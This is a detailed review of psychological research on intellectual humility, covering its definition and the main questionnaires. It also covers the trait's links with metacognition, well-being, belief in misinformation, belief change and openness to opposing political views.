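# Intellectual humility in psychological research: its correlates and effects

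## What intellectual humility means and how it is measured

Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and one's knowledge incomplete. Suppose a woman feels sure that the last train leaves at 11.40, then remembers that she learnt the time two years ago and looks it up. She still believes the train leaves at 11.40 when she checks, but she has noticed how weak her evidence is.

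Philosophers have long discussed intellectual humility as a virtue, but psychologists first studied its opposite, unjustified certainty. According to Leary's *The Psychology of Intellectual Humility* (2018), that research began after the Second World War with the authoritarian personality, a set of traits that includes the conviction that people who disagree are misguided or even evil. This work concerned the political right, and in 1960 Milton Rokeach published a measure of dogmatism that was broader in scope. Questionnaires on intellectual humility itself date mostly from the 2010s. There are now more than a dozen measures, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intellectual Humility*, and researchers rely on self-report far more than on any other method.

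Much of the interest in intellectual humility comes from a hope that humbler citizens would believe fewer falsehoods and treat their opponents better. Showing that humbler people differ from others in these ways does not establish that humility causes the difference. Researchers who have shown both still have to show that some exercise or training can make people humbler and thereby produce the benefit.

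### Neighbouring traits

Intellectual humility differs from modesty, which concerns credit and attention. A modest chess champion does not bring up her titles, but she may still refuse to reconsider her political views. Low self-confidence, like intellectual humility, makes people doubt their beliefs, but for a different reason. An unconfident student doubts his answer because he thinks poorly of his own mind, while a humble student doubts it because he knows he read a single source in a hurry. Open-mindedness, which means giving other views a fair hearing, is closer to intellectual humility, but a person can be open-minded without looking for weaknesses in her own view.

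Rokeach described dogmatism as a closed system of beliefs built around authority and accompanied by intolerance of outsiders. People can lack intellectual humility without such a system, for example by refusing to reconsider their view of the best route to the airport. Intellectual humility is also compatible with strong opinions. A doctor may judge one treatment better than every alternative and still accept that later trials could prove her wrong.

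Philosophers disagree about what intellectual humility is. Ballantyne's review, *Recent work on intellectual humility*, includes one account that equates it with assessing oneself accurately and another that equates it with having little concern for oneself. An Aristotelian tradition places it midway between arrogance and diffidence, so a person can doubt himself too much. On the questionnaires, however, a respondent who doubts everything he thinks gets the top score. *Developing intellectual humility* (2026), an interdisciplinary review, lists the difference between a virtue people ought to have and a trait they happen to have as one of the field's open theoretical problems.

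### The narrow and the broad account

Leary argues for defining intellectual humility narrowly, as recognising that one's beliefs may be false and attending to the limits of the evidence and of one's ability to judge it. Listening, conceding and being courteous are possible results. If the definition includes them, researchers can't test whether recognising one's fallibility leads to them. People also behave humbly for other reasons, as when a junior employee keeps quiet in front of his boss. And a measure that adds several features together can give the same score to a rude person who doubts their beliefs and a courteous person who is certain of them.

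Broad accounts of intellectual humility require people to recognise that their beliefs may be false, and also to respect others' thinking, be willing to admit error and want to find the truth. Defenders of these accounts can argue that the first requirement is not enough. A professor could grant in private that any of his theories may be false, yet interrupt his colleagues, never concede a point in public and read only work by people who agree with him, and few people would call him humble. Developmental, educational and clinical psychologists tend to favour a broad account, while cognitive psychologists tend to favour a narrow one that includes only the first requirement.

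Both camps agree that humility at least involves recognising one's ignorance and fallibility. A compromise based on this agreement treats that recognition as the metacognitive core of humility (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking) and treats respect and humble conduct as expressions of it. This is useful because researchers can measure the core and its expressions separately and test how closely they are related. The German data below suggest that they may be only weakly related.

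### The two main questionnaires

Leary and his colleagues published the General Intellectual Humility Scale in 2017. They wrote a pool of statements, tested 23 of them on 300 online participants and kept six. Respondents rate each statement on a five-point scale from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". The most central item is "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." The scale is broader than the theory behind it, with one item about valuing other people's opinions and another about enjoying finding out something that contradicts what one thinks. Agreeing with any of the six items raises the score, so a respondent who agrees with everything is rated as humble.

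The Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale, by the psychologists Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse, has 22 items and follows the broad account. Half are reverse-coded, so strong agreement with "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas" gets the lowest score. The scoring sheet, *Intellectual Humility Scale* (2023), divides the items into four subscales. Five items on independence of intellect and ego measure whether people take disagreement personally. Another five cover openness to revising one's viewpoint, six cover respect for others' viewpoints, and six cover lack of intellectual overconfidence. Users can total all the items or score each subscale separately. Scores are fairly stable, with a correlation of .75 between two sittings a month apart and .70 after three months.

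Leary's group objected that the total score measures the wrong thing. Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse had used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers, and had found one general dimension above the four subscales. A subscale's loading shows how closely it follows that dimension. Respect for others' viewpoints loaded at .988, while lack of overconfidence, the subscale closest to what Leary means by humility, loaded at .259. Squaring the loadings gives the variance each subscale shares with the general dimension, which is about 98 per cent for respect and 7 per cent for lack of overconfidence.

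The objection is stronger for the statistical factor than for the total score that users calculate. Knöchelmann, Kemmer and Cohrs (2026), in *Intellectual Humility*, gave four humility scales to 698 German adults, with quotas to match the population in age, gender and education. In their statistical model, the comprehensive scale's overall factor correlated .85 with respect and .42 with lack of overconfidence, the same order as before but with a smaller gap. With plain averages, the correlations were .74 and .65, both somewhat inflated because each subscale is part of the total. The model also fitted the German answers worse once it included an overall factor, which is a bigger problem for anyone who reports a single score.

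### What the first correlations showed

Most findings in this field are correlations. A correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, two measures rise together in a perfect linear relationship, at −1 one falls as the other rises in a perfect linear relationship, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, count .10 as small, .20 as medium and .30 as large, following a survey of typical results in personality research. Squaring r gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so measures with a "large" correlation of .30 share only 9 per cent of their variance.

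In the first study of the General Intellectual Humility Scale, Leary's group gave it and various established questionnaires to two online samples of 202 and 200 people.

| Measure | Sample size | r with intellectual humility |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 200 | .33 |
| Openness to ideas | 202 | .40 |
| Need for cognition (enjoying effortful thought) | 202 | .34 |
| Dogmatism, Rokeach's scale | 202 | −.20 |
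| Dogmatism, Altemeyer's scale | 202 | −.49 |
| Intolerance of ambiguity | 202 | −.32 |
| Self-righteousness | 200 | −.35 |
| Narcissism | 202 | −.04 |
| Social desirability | 202 | .03 |

Roughly as the definition predicts, intellectual humility overlaps with openness and low dogmatism but is distinct from both. The two dogmatism results differ in large part because the dogmatism scales differ, correlating only .55 with each other. The lack of any link with narcissism is more surprising. Leary's group concluded that the humility scale measures arrogance about one's beliefs, not arrogance about oneself, which would also explain the result for self-righteousness.

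Social desirability is the tendency to describe oneself in a flattering light. The correlation of .03 suggested that this tendency had little effect on answers to a questionnaire about a virtue, but the German study found a stronger link. There, the six-item scale correlated .23 with a measure of overstating one's good qualities, just above the limit of .20 that Knöchelmann and colleagues had set in advance. The comprehensive scale also exceeded that limit.

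This table does not establish cause and effect. Openness might make people humble, the habit of doubting one's views might make them more open, or a good education might foster both. The questionnaires also rely on the same people describing themselves on both measures, so a tendency to flatter oneself or to tick "agree" can raise both scores together.

### Whether people can report their own humility

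Average scores in Leary's two samples were 3.87 and 3.85 out of 5, so most respondents thought themselves fairly humble. People might answer that way because they are humble or because they have no idea how they come across. Westbrook's (2021) dissertation, *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale*, starts from the concern that people low in humility may lack the insight to report it. Rudnev and colleagues call this the "humility paradox" and add that arrogant people may sincerely believe they are open to correction, while humble people, aware of their own failings, may rate themselves lower. The highest scorers could therefore be the least humble.

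Alfano, Iurino and colleagues (2017), in *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, compared self-ratings on their 23-item scale with informants' ratings and found correlations between .28 and .47 across four subscales. The correlations would be near zero or negative if arrogance generally produced high self-ratings, so the strong form of the paradox is probably wrong as a general rule. The weaker form could still hold, because self-ratings and informants' ratings share only about 8 to 22 per cent of their variance. Since friends may also be poor judges, Meagher, Leman and colleagues (2015) compared self-assessments with the consensus of a whole group, beginning with people who had not known each other before.

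Evidence on whether scale scores match behaviour is mixed. Alfano and colleagues studied over-claiming, the habit of claiming knowledge one does not have. Their open-mindedness subscale accounted for more than half as much of the variation in over-claiming as six broad personality traits combined. However, Knöchelmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hanel and colleagues in which linguists coded real conversations for humble behaviour, such as interrupting less and stating opinions tentatively. This behaviour was not associated with scores on the comprehensive scale.

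"Intellectual humility questionnaires fail to predict metacognitive skill" (Costello, Newton, Lin and Pennycook, 2023) is also cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science as calling into question what the self-reports assess. Metacognitive skill here means knowing when one is right. Suppose two people each answer seven of ten questions correctly. One is 90 per cent sure of her correct answers and 55 per cent sure of her wrong ones, while the other is 80 per cent sure of every answer. Their average confidence is almost identical, but only the first is more confident when she is right. If humility consists in recognising the limits of one's knowledge, people who score high on the questionnaires should resemble her. If the questionnaires cannot identify people like her, they may be measuring how humble people think they are.

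Other studies have linked intellectual humility to insight into one's own judgements. *Intellectual Humility Links to Metacognitive Ability*, a preprint, reports a survey of 999 Americans who read summaries of invented studies on renewable energy, chose between two interpretations of each and stated their confidence. Humbler participants picked the correct interpretation more often. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely, even after the analysis adjusted for their better accuracy. They were no less confident overall, which fits a view of humility as well-placed doubt better than a view of it as general doubt. Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024) also found a link with such insight in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*. However, the preprint describes earlier results as inconsistent, and one task about renewable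 energy cannot establish that the link holds for every topic. Costello and colleagues' objection to the questionnaires therefore remains unresolved, but it hardly refutes them.

### Whether the scales measure the same thing

Earlier American studies had found correlations of .61 to .71 between the general and the comprehensive scale. In Germany the correlation was .47, which is still large by the usual benchmarks but low for two scales that share a name. The general scale correlated .52 with the comprehensive scale's openness to revision and .50 with its respect for others, but only .16 with lack of overconfidence. Leary's group had built the general scale to capture the core of humility, and had singled out lack of overconfidence as the subscale closest to that core. Differences in wording may explain part of the weak correlation, since saying "I may be wrong" is easier than denying that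 one's ideas are usually better than other people's.

Knöchelmann and colleagues also tested a scale of specific intellectual humility, which measures humility about a single issue rather than about beliefs in general. Respondents chose a topic on which they held a clear opinion, such as rent caps or gendered language. The specific scale correlated .31 with the general scale and .25 with the comprehensive one, which suggests that people can be humble about most things but certain about a particular issue.

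The choice of scale changed the result when the team tried to predict affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own side and about the other, after controlling for openness, need for cognition and several other traits. Higher specific humility went with less polarisation (β = −.13, where β is a regression weight on a scale similar to r). Scores on the general scale did not reliably predict polarisation. Higher totals on the comprehensive scale and on Alfano's scale went with slightly more polarisation (β = .13 and .14), the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The comparison is uneven because the team used the specific scale to predict feelings about people on either side of the chosen topic, and the other three to predict feelings about political parties. Even so, a claim that intellectual humility predicts something is hard to interpret without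 knowing which questionnaire the researchers used.

### Asking about particular disagreements

All the general scales treat humility as a trait, meaning how humble a person is on the whole. State humility is how humble a person is in one situation or about one issue, and some personality psychologists regard a trait as just the distribution of a person's states. To answer a trait item honestly, respondents would have to recall every time evidence went against them, judge their conduct each time and take an average, which Rudnev and colleagues doubt anyone does.

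They asked instead about particular events. Participants recalled three recent differences of opinion: one of their own choosing, one in which they turned out to be wrong, and one in which they turned out to be right. For each, they described where and when it happened, then answered six questions about what they had thought and done, such as whether they had listened carefully. They first answered each question yes or no, and those who said yes then reported how much. The team developed this format through thirty interviews in rural Honduras, where people had trouble with numerical ratings and disliked the word "disagreement".

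After removing hundreds of bot-like replies, the researchers kept 357 English-speaking and 236 Spanish-speaking participants in the United States, somewhat fewer than the combined 633 in their abstract. In Honduras they interviewed 2,567 adults from 136 villages. Variation within persons, from one disagreement to another, made up 74 per cent of the total variation in humility in the English-speaking sample, 81 per cent in the Spanish-speaking sample and 56 per cent in Honduras, so the abstract's range of 74 to 81 per cent covers only the US samples. Some of the variation within persons also comes from the study's design, since the researchers asked each person for contrasting episodes. In all three samples, people reported more humility in disagreements where they had been wrong than in those where they had been right.

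In the English-speaking sample, a person's score across the three events correlated .28 with the General Intellectual Humility Scale, a trait scale. That is a fairly strong correlation for two such different methods, and it is evidence against the idea that high self-ratings are usually a sign of arrogance. The new score was unrelated to social desirability (−.01) and correlated negatively with narcissism (−.24), whereas the trait scale had shown no relation to narcissism. But the new score also correlated .35 with agreeableness, and it correlated more strongly with considering diverse viewpoints (.53) than with recognising the limits of one's knowledge (.32), so it leans towards the interpersonal side of humility.

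In Honduras, villagers reported more humility when they disagreed with someone of higher status, such as a parent or supervisor. Women scored slightly lower than men, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for women more often recalling disagreements with people of lower status, such as their children. Rudnev and colleagues interpret this as evidence that situations strongly shape humility, but it could equally reflect deference. A man can listen carefully to his father without suspecting that he himself is wrong, and the narrow account is meant to avoid confusing the two. The method also still depends on what people remember and choose to report about themselves.

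### Two kinds of humility and well-being

Findings on mental health can depend heavily on how intellectual humility is defined. In a conference abstract, *Does Intellectual Humility Reflect "Healthy" Personality?*, Bowes, Lee and Latzman (2021) reported that people who scored higher on humility measures tended to show fewer features of psychopathology in two samples. In *Metacognitive and Interpersonal Intellectual Humility Are Asymmetrically Associated with Well-Being*, Prinzing, Bowes and colleagues (2026) separated these two aspects of the trait and found that they related differently to well-being.

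Dolan (2026) describes the studies in *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health*, a report for the news site PsyPost. In the first, 400 American adults, matched to the population in age, sex and race, rated themselves on metacognitive items about questioning their own opinions and on interpersonal items about learning from others. People high in the interpersonal form reported more pleasant feelings, more meaning in life and fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, while people high in the metacognitive form reported the opposite on all of these measures. The researchers also checked whether a moderate amount was best, as the Aristotelian view would suggest, and found no sign that it was.

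The second study followed 2,526 students at 14 American colleges and universities through four surveys over two years. The same contrast appeared between students, and part of it also appeared within individual students over time. When a student's interpersonal humility rose above its usual level, meaning in life also rose and depressive symptoms fell. When metacognitive humility rose, so did depression and anxiety. Fixed differences between students can't explain these within-person changes, but the direction of causation remains open, and low mood may well lead people to dwell on their own mistakes. Prinzing and colleagues think an effect of mood on humility is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because it is hard to see why feeling better would make people respect others more and question themselves less.

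The sample item for the metacognitive form, "I question my own opinions, positions, and viewpoints because they could be wrong", is one of Leary's six items. A researcher who equates humility with such items would conclude that humility is associated with worse mental health. One who uses the total score on the comprehensive scale would combine self-doubt with respect for others, and would add items on whether disagreement makes the respondent feel small or insignificant. Those last items come close to measuring distress, and they are reverse-coded, so people who feel less distress score as more humble.

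## Evidence, knowledge and misinformation

People who accept that they may be wrong have a reason to examine evidence carefully, learn from it and give up beliefs it contradicts. Researchers have tested each step separately, and the results are strongest for judging arguments and weakest for changing beliefs.

### Strong and weak arguments

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, humbler people are "more attuned to the strength of persuasive arguments". The finding comes from an experiment on flossing in the paper that introduced the General Intellectual Humility Scale. Leary's group recruited 396 adults online, gave them the scale and asked how often they had flossed in the past week. Each participant then read a randomly assigned essay in favour of flossing, which gave either scientific reasons from dental experts or anecdotes from ordinary people. Participants rated how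 strong, convincing and scientific the evidence was on three nine-point scales, and the researchers added the three ratings together.

Among people who rarely flossed, those high in humility rated the strong essay 4.38 points above the weak one. Those low in humility rated it only 1.31 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Regular flossers preferred the strong essay whatever their humility. The researchers calculated these gaps from a regression on the whole sample, not from separate groups. "High" means one standard deviation above the average, and "low" and "rarely" mean one below.

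This was a three-way interaction, in which the gap between ratings of the two essays widened with humility only among people who did not floss regularly. The interaction was statistically significant (p = .008) but explained only 1.5 per cent of the variance in ratings. Leary's group had expected something of the kind, reasoning that regular flossers already agree with the essay and have little reason to inspect its arguments. Even so, the encyclopedia's summary is too broad, because the result held only when the argument challenged what people were doing.

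The other outcomes were mixed. The same three-way pattern appeared when participants reported how far the essay had changed their view of flossing (p = .01). They also rated eight reasons to floss, such as preventing gum disease or strengthening the fingers. Across the whole sample, humbler people distinguished more sharply between the better and worse reasons. This supports the broad summary, though humility explained only 1.8 per cent of the variance. The researchers had sorted the reasons by participants' average ratings, so humbler people were agreeing more closely with the consensus. Humility was unrelated to how often people intended to floss in the coming week.

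The American survey on renewable energy is a partial conceptual replication of the flossing experiment, since its humbler participants were also better at judging evidence. It did not test the flossing experiment's distinctive result, that this advantage depends on the evidence being personally relevant.

### Knowledge and insight into one's own ability

If humbler people handle evidence better, they might also know more. *Links between intellectual humility and acquiring knowledge* (Krumrei-Mancuso, Haggard and colleagues, 2019) reports five studies with a total of 1,189 participants. Some used a short questionnaire about being a know-it-all and willingness to learn from others, and the rest used the comprehensive scale. Jarrett (2019) points out in *People with greater intellectual humility have superior general knowledge* that the different measures make the studies hard to compare.

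The main result comes from 604 adults who took the comprehensive scale online. Dolan (2019), in *Intellectually humble people tend to possess more knowledge, study finds*, reports that humbler people were better at telling real concepts from invented ones and less likely to claim familiarity with things that did not exist. These findings overlap. If two women recognise the same real terms but one also claims to know five invented ones, she scores lower on telling real from invented, even though both know the same amount.

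On the short questionnaire, however, humbler college students had slightly lower grades. Jarrett suggests that students with high grades may reasonably conclude that they are clever, and have not yet had many chances to find out how wrong they can be. Humility was also unrelated to scores on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, reasoning and spatial ability.

Intellectual humility did predict how well people thought they had done on those tests, but accounts of this result differ. Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues report that humbler people underestimated their ability, whereas Dolan writes that less humble people overestimated theirs. Bowes (2019), in *Expanding the Nomological Network of Intellectual Humility*, cites the same work as evidence that humbler people estimated their performance more accurately. All three accounts could fit a pattern in which self-estimates fall as humility rises while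 actual performance stays level. Whether humility then makes people more accurate depends on whether the average person overestimates or underestimates their performance.

In two studies by Teo, Lim and Tong (2023), participants tended to overestimate their performance on a test, and humbler participants did so less. The test was of logical reasoning in one study (258 participants) and English fluency in the other (214). But the researchers measured general humility, not intellectual humility. Bowes gave 573 adults several measures of intellectual humility and looked for a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people who score lowest overrate themselves most. She found little consistent evidence that people low in intellectual humility were overconfident in this way.

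Intellectual humility seems to go with avoiding over-claiming (claiming knowledge one lacks) more reliably than with judging one's own ability correctly. Earlier studies reviewed by Bowes found that humbler people were better at separating real items from invented ones. Bowes and Fazio (2024), in *Intellectual humility and misinformation receptivity*, cite another 2024 paper, by Bowes and other colleagues, with the same result. In that paper, humbler people were also less inclined to find profundity in grand but meaningless sentences.

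Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues' last two studies suggest why humbler people might learn more. Humbler participants described themselves as more curious, more reflective and more interested in learning for its own sake than for rewards such as grades. As Jarrett notes, however, nobody had followed people over time to see whether humility or learning comes first. Humility may lead people to learn, but learning a subject may also make people humbler by showing them how much of it they do not know.

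### Belief in misinformation

Misinformation receptivity is the tendency to believe false claims or to act on them. Bowes and Fazio combined 469 correlations between this tendency and intellectual humility, taken from 27 papers with 33,814 participants. In the table below, a negative figure for beliefs means humbler people believed fewer falsehoods. A positive figure for intentions and behaviours means they were more inclined to act on good evidence or to avoid spreading falsehoods.

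| Outcome | People | r with humility | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All false beliefs** | 31,107 | −.15 | −.41 to .11 |
| Conspiracy theories | 22,759 | −.11 | −.36 to .13 |
| Pseudoscience | 23,670 | −.20 | −.48 to .08 |
| Fake news | 7,035 | −.12 | −.29 to .06 |
| **All intentions** | 7,473 | .13 | −.07 to .33 |
| Investigating misinformation | 1,482 | .29 | .02 to .56 |
| Getting vaccinated | 596 | .11 | −.04 to .27 |
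| Not sharing fake news | 6,050 | .06 | −.08 to .20 |
| **All behaviours** | 19,399 | .30 | .03 to .57 |
| COVID-19 precautions | 17,686 | .34 | .09 to .59 |

A correlation of −.15 means that humility and false belief share about 2 per cent of their variance, so knowing that someone is humbler than average only slightly improves a guess about their beliefs. If the two measures are jointly normal, about 55 per cent of people above the median in humility fall below the median in false belief (½ + arcsin(.15)/π), compared with 50 per cent if there were no correlation.

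The correlations also varied widely around the average. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean, −.19 to −.12, shows how precisely Bowes and Fazio have estimated it. The 90 per cent prediction interval, −.41 to .11, shows where the true correlation would probably fall in a similar new study. Because this interval includes zero, some such studies should find no link, or find that humbler people believe more falsehoods. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, about one in six is above zero. Most of the variation arose within samples, so the same people could produce quite different correlations depending on which questionnaires the researchers compared.

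Bowes and Fazio also checked for publication bias, which arises when journals publish striking results and weak ones go unpublished. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so under such bias the least precise studies tend to report the largest effects. A test called PET checks for that relationship. If it appears, a follow-up called PEESE estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. PET was significant for conspiracy beliefs and for behaviours, but the corrections made both correlations stronger, from −.11 to −.21 for conspiracy beliefs and from .30 to .50 for behaviours. Correcting for unpublished null results would normally make correlations weaker. The corrected figures are also unreliable, because these methods become unstable when results vary as much as they do here.

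### Which part of humility matters

On the comprehensive scale, lack of intellectual overconfidence best predicted lower belief in misinformation, with coefficients between −.21 and −.28. Respect for others' viewpoints was the weakest predictor, at −.04 to −.08. Bowes and Fazio class lack of overconfidence as a blend of several features and respect as purely relational, so they conclude that broad measures work better than narrow ones.

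The result also supports the narrow account of humility, since Leary's group considered lack of overconfidence the subscale closest to its own definition. A person who thinks his ideas are usually better than other people's has little reason to defer to a virologist. Respect offers less protection against misinformation, because a respectful person can listen courteously to a conspiracy theory and then believe it. The narrow account less easily explains why openness to revising one's viewpoint, which is also about one's own thinking, was a weaker predictor than lack of overconfidence.

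The wording of the items could also produce some of this pattern. Agreeing with an item lowers the humility score on the two subscales that predicted best, lack of overconfidence and independence of intellect and ego, but raises it on respect and openness. A respondent who tends to tick "agree" will also endorse more false claims. That habit would strengthen the negative correlation for the first two subscales and weaken it for respect and openness. Bowes and Fazio acknowledge that response biases may have distorted their estimates, but their analysis cannot separate this explanation from the others.

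The correlation of .30 for behaviour, the most impressive-looking figure in the table, shows mainly that people who called themselves open-minded also said they took precautions during the pandemic. Of the 60 correlations behind it, 47 concern self-reported COVID-19 precautions, such as keeping one's distance or washing one's hands. Thirty-five of the 60 use a single humility measure, the open-mindedness subscale of Alfano's questionnaire. The estimate was .05 for general health behaviours and .14 for seeking out opposing information, and neither differed reliably from zero.

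### Better discernment or more doubt

On a questionnaire that lists only conspiracy theories, someone who rejects every claim gets the best score. Humbler people might therefore do well on such measures because they doubt everything. Researchers can use signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, to measure discernment (the ability to tell true from false) separately from response bias (a general leaning towards one answer).

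Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 30 true and 30 false headlines. Anna accepts 6 of the false ones and rejects 6 of the true ones. Ben accepts 2 of the false ones and rejects 14 of the true ones. Anna gets 48 headlines right and Ben gets 44, but Ben would score higher on a test that used only false headlines.

Prike and colleagues gave 246 people a test of this kind, with 30 true and 30 false headlines, and three humility scales. Humbler participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and humility had no significant link with response bias. Participants could also withhold judgements they did not trust, and humbler people were better at choosing which ones to withhold. This is good evidence that humility involves more than general doubt. However, a correlation in a sample of 246 must reach about .13 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a slight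 bias towards judging headlines false.

In a study by Koetke and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *People with greater intellectual humility show greater scrutiny toward fake news* (2021), participants saw two real and two fake headlines about COVID-19. Intellectually humbler participants said they were more likely to investigate the fake headlines, for instance by checking the source, but no more likely to investigate the real ones. Three studies with 889 participants in *Fallibility Salience Increases Intellectual Humility* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) found that investigating political claims improved people's judgement of how accurate the claims were.

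Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, conclude that humility selectively filters out bad information. They assigned 99 Polish students to read one of three AI-written dialogues about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one claimed that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one described electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles. Humility about one's health beliefs correlated −.39 and −.46 with the perceived credibility of the two pseudoscientific dialogues and −.04 with that of the accurate one. But each group had only 33 students. To show selectivity, the correlations must also differ from one another, not just from zero. An approximate comparison of the accurate dialogue with the other two gives p-values of about .15 and .07, so the differences could be due to chance.

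A broader study gave weaker evidence that humility is linked to discernment. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) measured 15 traits, including intellectual humility, and asked people to judge true and false claims about politics in one study and COVID-19 vaccines in the other. In both studies, discernment was better among people who scored high on cognitive reflection (overriding a wrong first intuition) or actively open-minded thinking, and worse among those who were prone to conspiracy thinking or found meaningless sentences profound. Hubeny and colleagues do not list humility among the traits linked to discernment in both studies. None of the 15 traits had a robust link with response bias, which agrees with Prike's result for humility. Humility may go with discernment partly because humble people tend to be reflective, in which case a measure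 of reflection would predict discernment better.

### Whether humble people change their minds

Judging a headline correctly is easier than giving up a belief. The General Intellectual Humility Scale includes the item "In the face of conflicting evidence, I am open to changing my opinions", but agreeing with it does not show that a person changes their opinions. Observing whether people look at opposing information provides stronger evidence, and measuring their beliefs before and after they see it provides stronger evidence still.

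For *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, Gollwitzer, Bao and Oettingen (2024) recruited 495 Americans who had not rejected the idea that childhood vaccines can be unsafe, and averaged their scores on three humility scales. Participants rated their beliefs about vaccines from 0 to 100, then could open up to five links to information in favour of vaccines or move on, and finally rated the same beliefs again. A second study repeated the procedure with 389 people who gave some credence to the claim that the 2020 presidential election was rigged against Donald Trump.

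Each extra point on the seven-point humility scale was associated with opening about 30 per cent more links in the vaccine study and 28 per cent more in the election study. People who opened more links also moved further from the false belief, but the shift was tiny. In the vaccine study, those who opened at least one link shifted by 1.4 points out of 100. Humility's indirect effect, through the extra links, was a shift of 0.08 points for each point on the humility scale. That estimate needs caution because the team collected more data after the result from its first sample was not statistically significant.

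Humility did not reliably predict immediate belief change in either study (p = .31 for vaccines and .07 for the election). After two months, however, belief in a rigged election had fallen further among humbler participants. The number of links participants had opened does not explain this, because it did not predict their beliefs at the follow-up. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that humbler people paid more attention to the evidence that emerged in the meantime. Only 198 of the 389 participants returned for the follow-up, which began on the day a mob stormed the Capitol.

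At the start of the election study, humbler participants tended to believe more strongly that the election was rigged (r = .21), the reverse of the usual finding. Each additional point of humility was associated with about six more points of false belief at the start and about six more points of decline over the two months. Humbler believers therefore ended at roughly the same level of belief as the rest.

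Bowes and Fazio suggest that the correlation may be positive because recruiting only believers narrows the range of beliefs, or because humility works differently in people already committed to a falsehood. A narrow range would normally shrink a negative correlation towards zero, as in the vaccine study, where the correlation was −.01, but would not usually turn it positive. Committed believers may see their doubts about the official account as open-mindedness and therefore rate themselves as humble. However, the vaccine sample averaged only 48 out of 100 on the belief scale, so its members were not strongly committed on average.

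The source of the opposing information may matter too. Gollwitzer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Rodriguez and colleagues in which people met someone with the opposite religious view. Those who were humble about their religious beliefs were more likely to revise them, but only if they thought the other person was also humble, an impression that links on a screen don't give.

*Intellectual humility: from views of knowledge to views of people*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, describes research in which humbler people were less likely to change their attitude in both groups studied. The post suggests that humble people may need better reasons to change their minds, since they tolerate ambiguity and notice weak arguments. Someone who has already considered the other side's case also learns little from hearing it again. Belief change is therefore a fair test of humility only when researchers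 know how strong the new evidence is and how much of it each person had already considered.

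## Openness to opposing views and political tolerance

Studies of humility in politics often conflate four outcomes: willingness to hear the other side, fair judgement of its arguments, warmth towards its members, and moderation of one's own views. A person can easily show one of these without the others. A lawyer reads her opponent's case closely in order to defeat it, and a man can love his brother while thinking his politics absurd. A woman who supports strict gun laws might read an essay by a gun owner, admit that one of its arguments is good, and like its author without moderating her own views.

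### Hearing the other side

*Intellectual Humility and Openness to the Opposing View* (Stevens, 2018) summarises two studies of willingness to listen by Porter and Schumann (2018), who used their own nine-item questionnaire about admitting the limits of one's knowledge and valuing other people's intellects. In the first, 181 college students imagined three classroom disagreements, rated possible reasons for a classmate's view and said how they would respond if the classmate wanted to talk it over. In the second, 188 American adults took positions on five issues, such as gun control and same-sex marriage, and imagined discussing the one that mattered most to them with an opponent. In both studies, humbler participants were more interested in learning about the opposing view and explained it more respectfully, for instance by attributing it to the complexity of the topic rather than the other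 person's stupidity. These links remained after adjustment for related personality traits.

A questionnaire that asks whether people value others' intellects may predict respect for opponents because it already measures that respect. But when Porter and Schumann separated those items from the ones about recognizing one's own limits, the items about limits still predicted openness, though the full scale predicted it best. The studies' reliance on imagined conversations is harder to resolve, as Jarrett (2018) notes in *Something we could use a little more of*. Someone who likes to think of himself as open-minded will describe himself that way both on the questionnaire and when imagining the conversation.

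A third study recorded what people chose to read. After taking a position on gun control or capital punishment, 169 American adults could open up to 14 reasons, seven for each side, which the researchers had written to look like other citizens' opinions. Humbler participants opened a larger share of opposing reasons, but only when the analysis controlled for how willing they were to spend time reading. Gollwitzer's vaccine and election studies partly support this finding, since humbler people opened more opposing links. But those studies offered no links for the participant's own side, so the results could reflect an interest in reading rather than an interest in opposing views.

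Intellectually humbler people also seem more willing to talk about politics. Krumrei-Mancuso and Newman (2021), in *Sociopolitical Intellectual Humility as a Predictor of Political Attitudes and Behavioral Intentions*, gave 852 American adults the comprehensive scale with new instructions to answer about their social and political beliefs. Those who scored higher reported less dislike and avoidance of political discussion (β = −.21), after controls for party, religious affiliation, income, education and the tendency to present oneself favorably.

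### Judging arguments fairly

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence or arguments more favourably because they support one's own side. Bowes, Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Stepping Outside the Echo Chamber*, measured it in samples of 498 and 477 adults. More intellectually humble participants showed less bias in both samples, across different tasks and political topics, and the link was equally strong on the left and the right. It remained when the researchers controlled for general humility. The result is therefore well replicated within one research team's work. However, as Bowes acknowledges in PsyPost's *Greater intellectual humility is associated with less political myside bias*, the team did not recruit political extremists, who probably find fair judgement hardest.

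Leary's group randomly assigned 188 American adults, half of them religious, to read an essay that praised religion, criticised it or presented both sides. Humbler readers agreed somewhat more with whichever essay they read, though humility explained only about 2 per cent of the variance.

This may be charity, but it may also be a habit of agreeing, since people who agree with everything score as humble on the general scale and will also endorse whichever essay they get. A third possible explanation is moderation. Humbler readers held less extreme views about religion, and a moderate can find something to accept in all three essays.

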